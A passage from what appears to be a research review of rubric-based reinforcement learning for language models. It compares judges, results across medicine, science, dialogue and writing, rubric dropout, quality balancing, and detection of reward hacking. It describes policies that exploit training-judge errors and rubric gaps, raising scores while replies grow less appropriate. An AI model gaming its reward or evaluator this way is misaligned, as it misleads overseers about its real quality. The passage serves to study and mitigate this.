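Physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored these replies against them. On another set of replies that physicians had marked, the model's agreement score with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On the criteria for complex responses, it scored 0.45, compared with the average physician's 0.57.

Other judges confirm that training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness, but not by how much:

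| Judge | Untrained model | Weighted sum | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 19.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 8.2 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training judge, so it may share the errors that the policy learned to exploit. GPT-5.6-luna also scored the policy trained on grouped criteria slightly higher than ProRubric's (22.4 vs. 20.3), so the benefit of rewriting the criteria is doubtful.

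The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with medical and science experts on single criteria about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. But the argument that the rubrics are incomplete rests on the panel's preferences between whole replies, which the researchers did not compare with experts' preferences. A blind comparison by physicians would be better evidence than another judge model.

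### Losses in medicine, gains in writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats the audit in four fields, with a separate policy for each. Here appropriateness is the average of four general criteria: the reply deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. The last two columns show how often judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's reply to the weighted-sum policy's, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

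| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

The paper attributes part of the pattern to what satisfies the criteria. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much reward as adding substance. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. A model trained on science has to add real content to earn more reward, but its replies still become less focused. The researchers could not explain why writing improved. The type of task may not be the cause of these differences, because the rubrics also differ, with 7.5 criteria per prompt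 in science and 27 to 32 in the other fields.

In science, the two judges gave opposite verdicts on the same replies. The trained policy's answers were more complete but much more repetitive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them better for their completeness despite their length. A researcher surveying a field might also prefer them, but someone with a quick question would not.

Because of these differences, developers can't assume that a result from medicine holds for writing, or the reverse. A model's HealthBench score may rise because its answers cover more, even as they become less appropriate. This may apply to *Rubrics on Trial*, where one model's completeness improved far more than its accuracy.

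The medical results may also be a poor guide to instruction following, where many criteria limit what a reply may contain. A policy that must keep to a word limit, for instance, cannot raise its score by adding all the information it can. In the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, replies became shorter as the rubric score rose. However, none of these audits tests a policy trained on rubrics with such limits.

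### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a rubric harder to exploit by leaving a random 30% or 50% of its criteria out of the reward at each training step. For the hikes request, one step might reward the number of trails, their order and the time format, and a later step might reward the headers, the paragraphs and the two replacements. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only on some steps. All the replies in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

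They tested this on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded replies to outside benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

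| Field and model size | All criteria | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in science at every model size. The medical gains are less certain, because a repeat of the 4B medical run with 50% of the criteria left out scored 23.1 instead of the original 26.2, no better than training on all the criteria.

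Dropout also only slows the decline. With half the criteria left out, the largest science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have produced a policy about ten points better than the late dropout policies.

Finding the peak requires a reliable signal, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. They have the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same replies without the rubric:

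gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it could not be used to tell when the panel's score had peaked.

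### Balancing and repairing rubrics

An independent test supports dropout and suggests that another remedy may work better. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that the score on conciseness criteria fell as the total rubric score rose in chat training. Few criteria covered conciseness, so the policy could neglect it and lose little reward. Their method sorts criteria into broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, calculates a separate GRPO advantage for each quality, and averages them. If a rubric has nine criteria about facts and one about style, style counts for half of the result instead of a tenth.

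With Qwen3-4B, the average scores late in training were:

| Test | All criteria, ordinary sum | Better of two dropout rates | Equal weight for each quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The GPQA result is useful because it does not depend on a judge, although 198 questions leave a wide margin of error. In medicine, where the criteria were already more evenly spread, the new method was no better than dropout. The ordinary policy hardly declined on ResearchQA in this study, whereas the science policies in the dropout study lost much of their score on it. A severe collapse is therefore not inevitable, and a stronger training judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may have helped prevent one.

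Balancing the qualities a rubric covers does not add the ones it omits. Xia and colleagues found that each prompt's rubric covered only some of the broad qualities. They propose filling the gaps with a preference reward model, counting only the part of its score that the rubric doesn't already explain. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

Other methods change how the verdicts combine. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* puts essential criteria first, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) accounts for dependencies between criteria, much as ComplexBench does. Changing the weights alone looks less promising. Tripling the weight of critical medical criteria did not raise appropriateness, and Yang and colleagues found that giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's replies differ most did worse than ordinary training.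 Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge giving graded scores may separate good replies from bad ones by a wider margin on one criterion than on another, so the first has more effect on the reward.

Developers also need to notice when a remedy has failed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adding a known bias to a judge, so that the researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit it. An automated monitor that read only the training logs could usually detect roughly when this began. Among the policies trained to follow instructions, those that learned to exploit the bias scored lower on IFBench than the model had before training.
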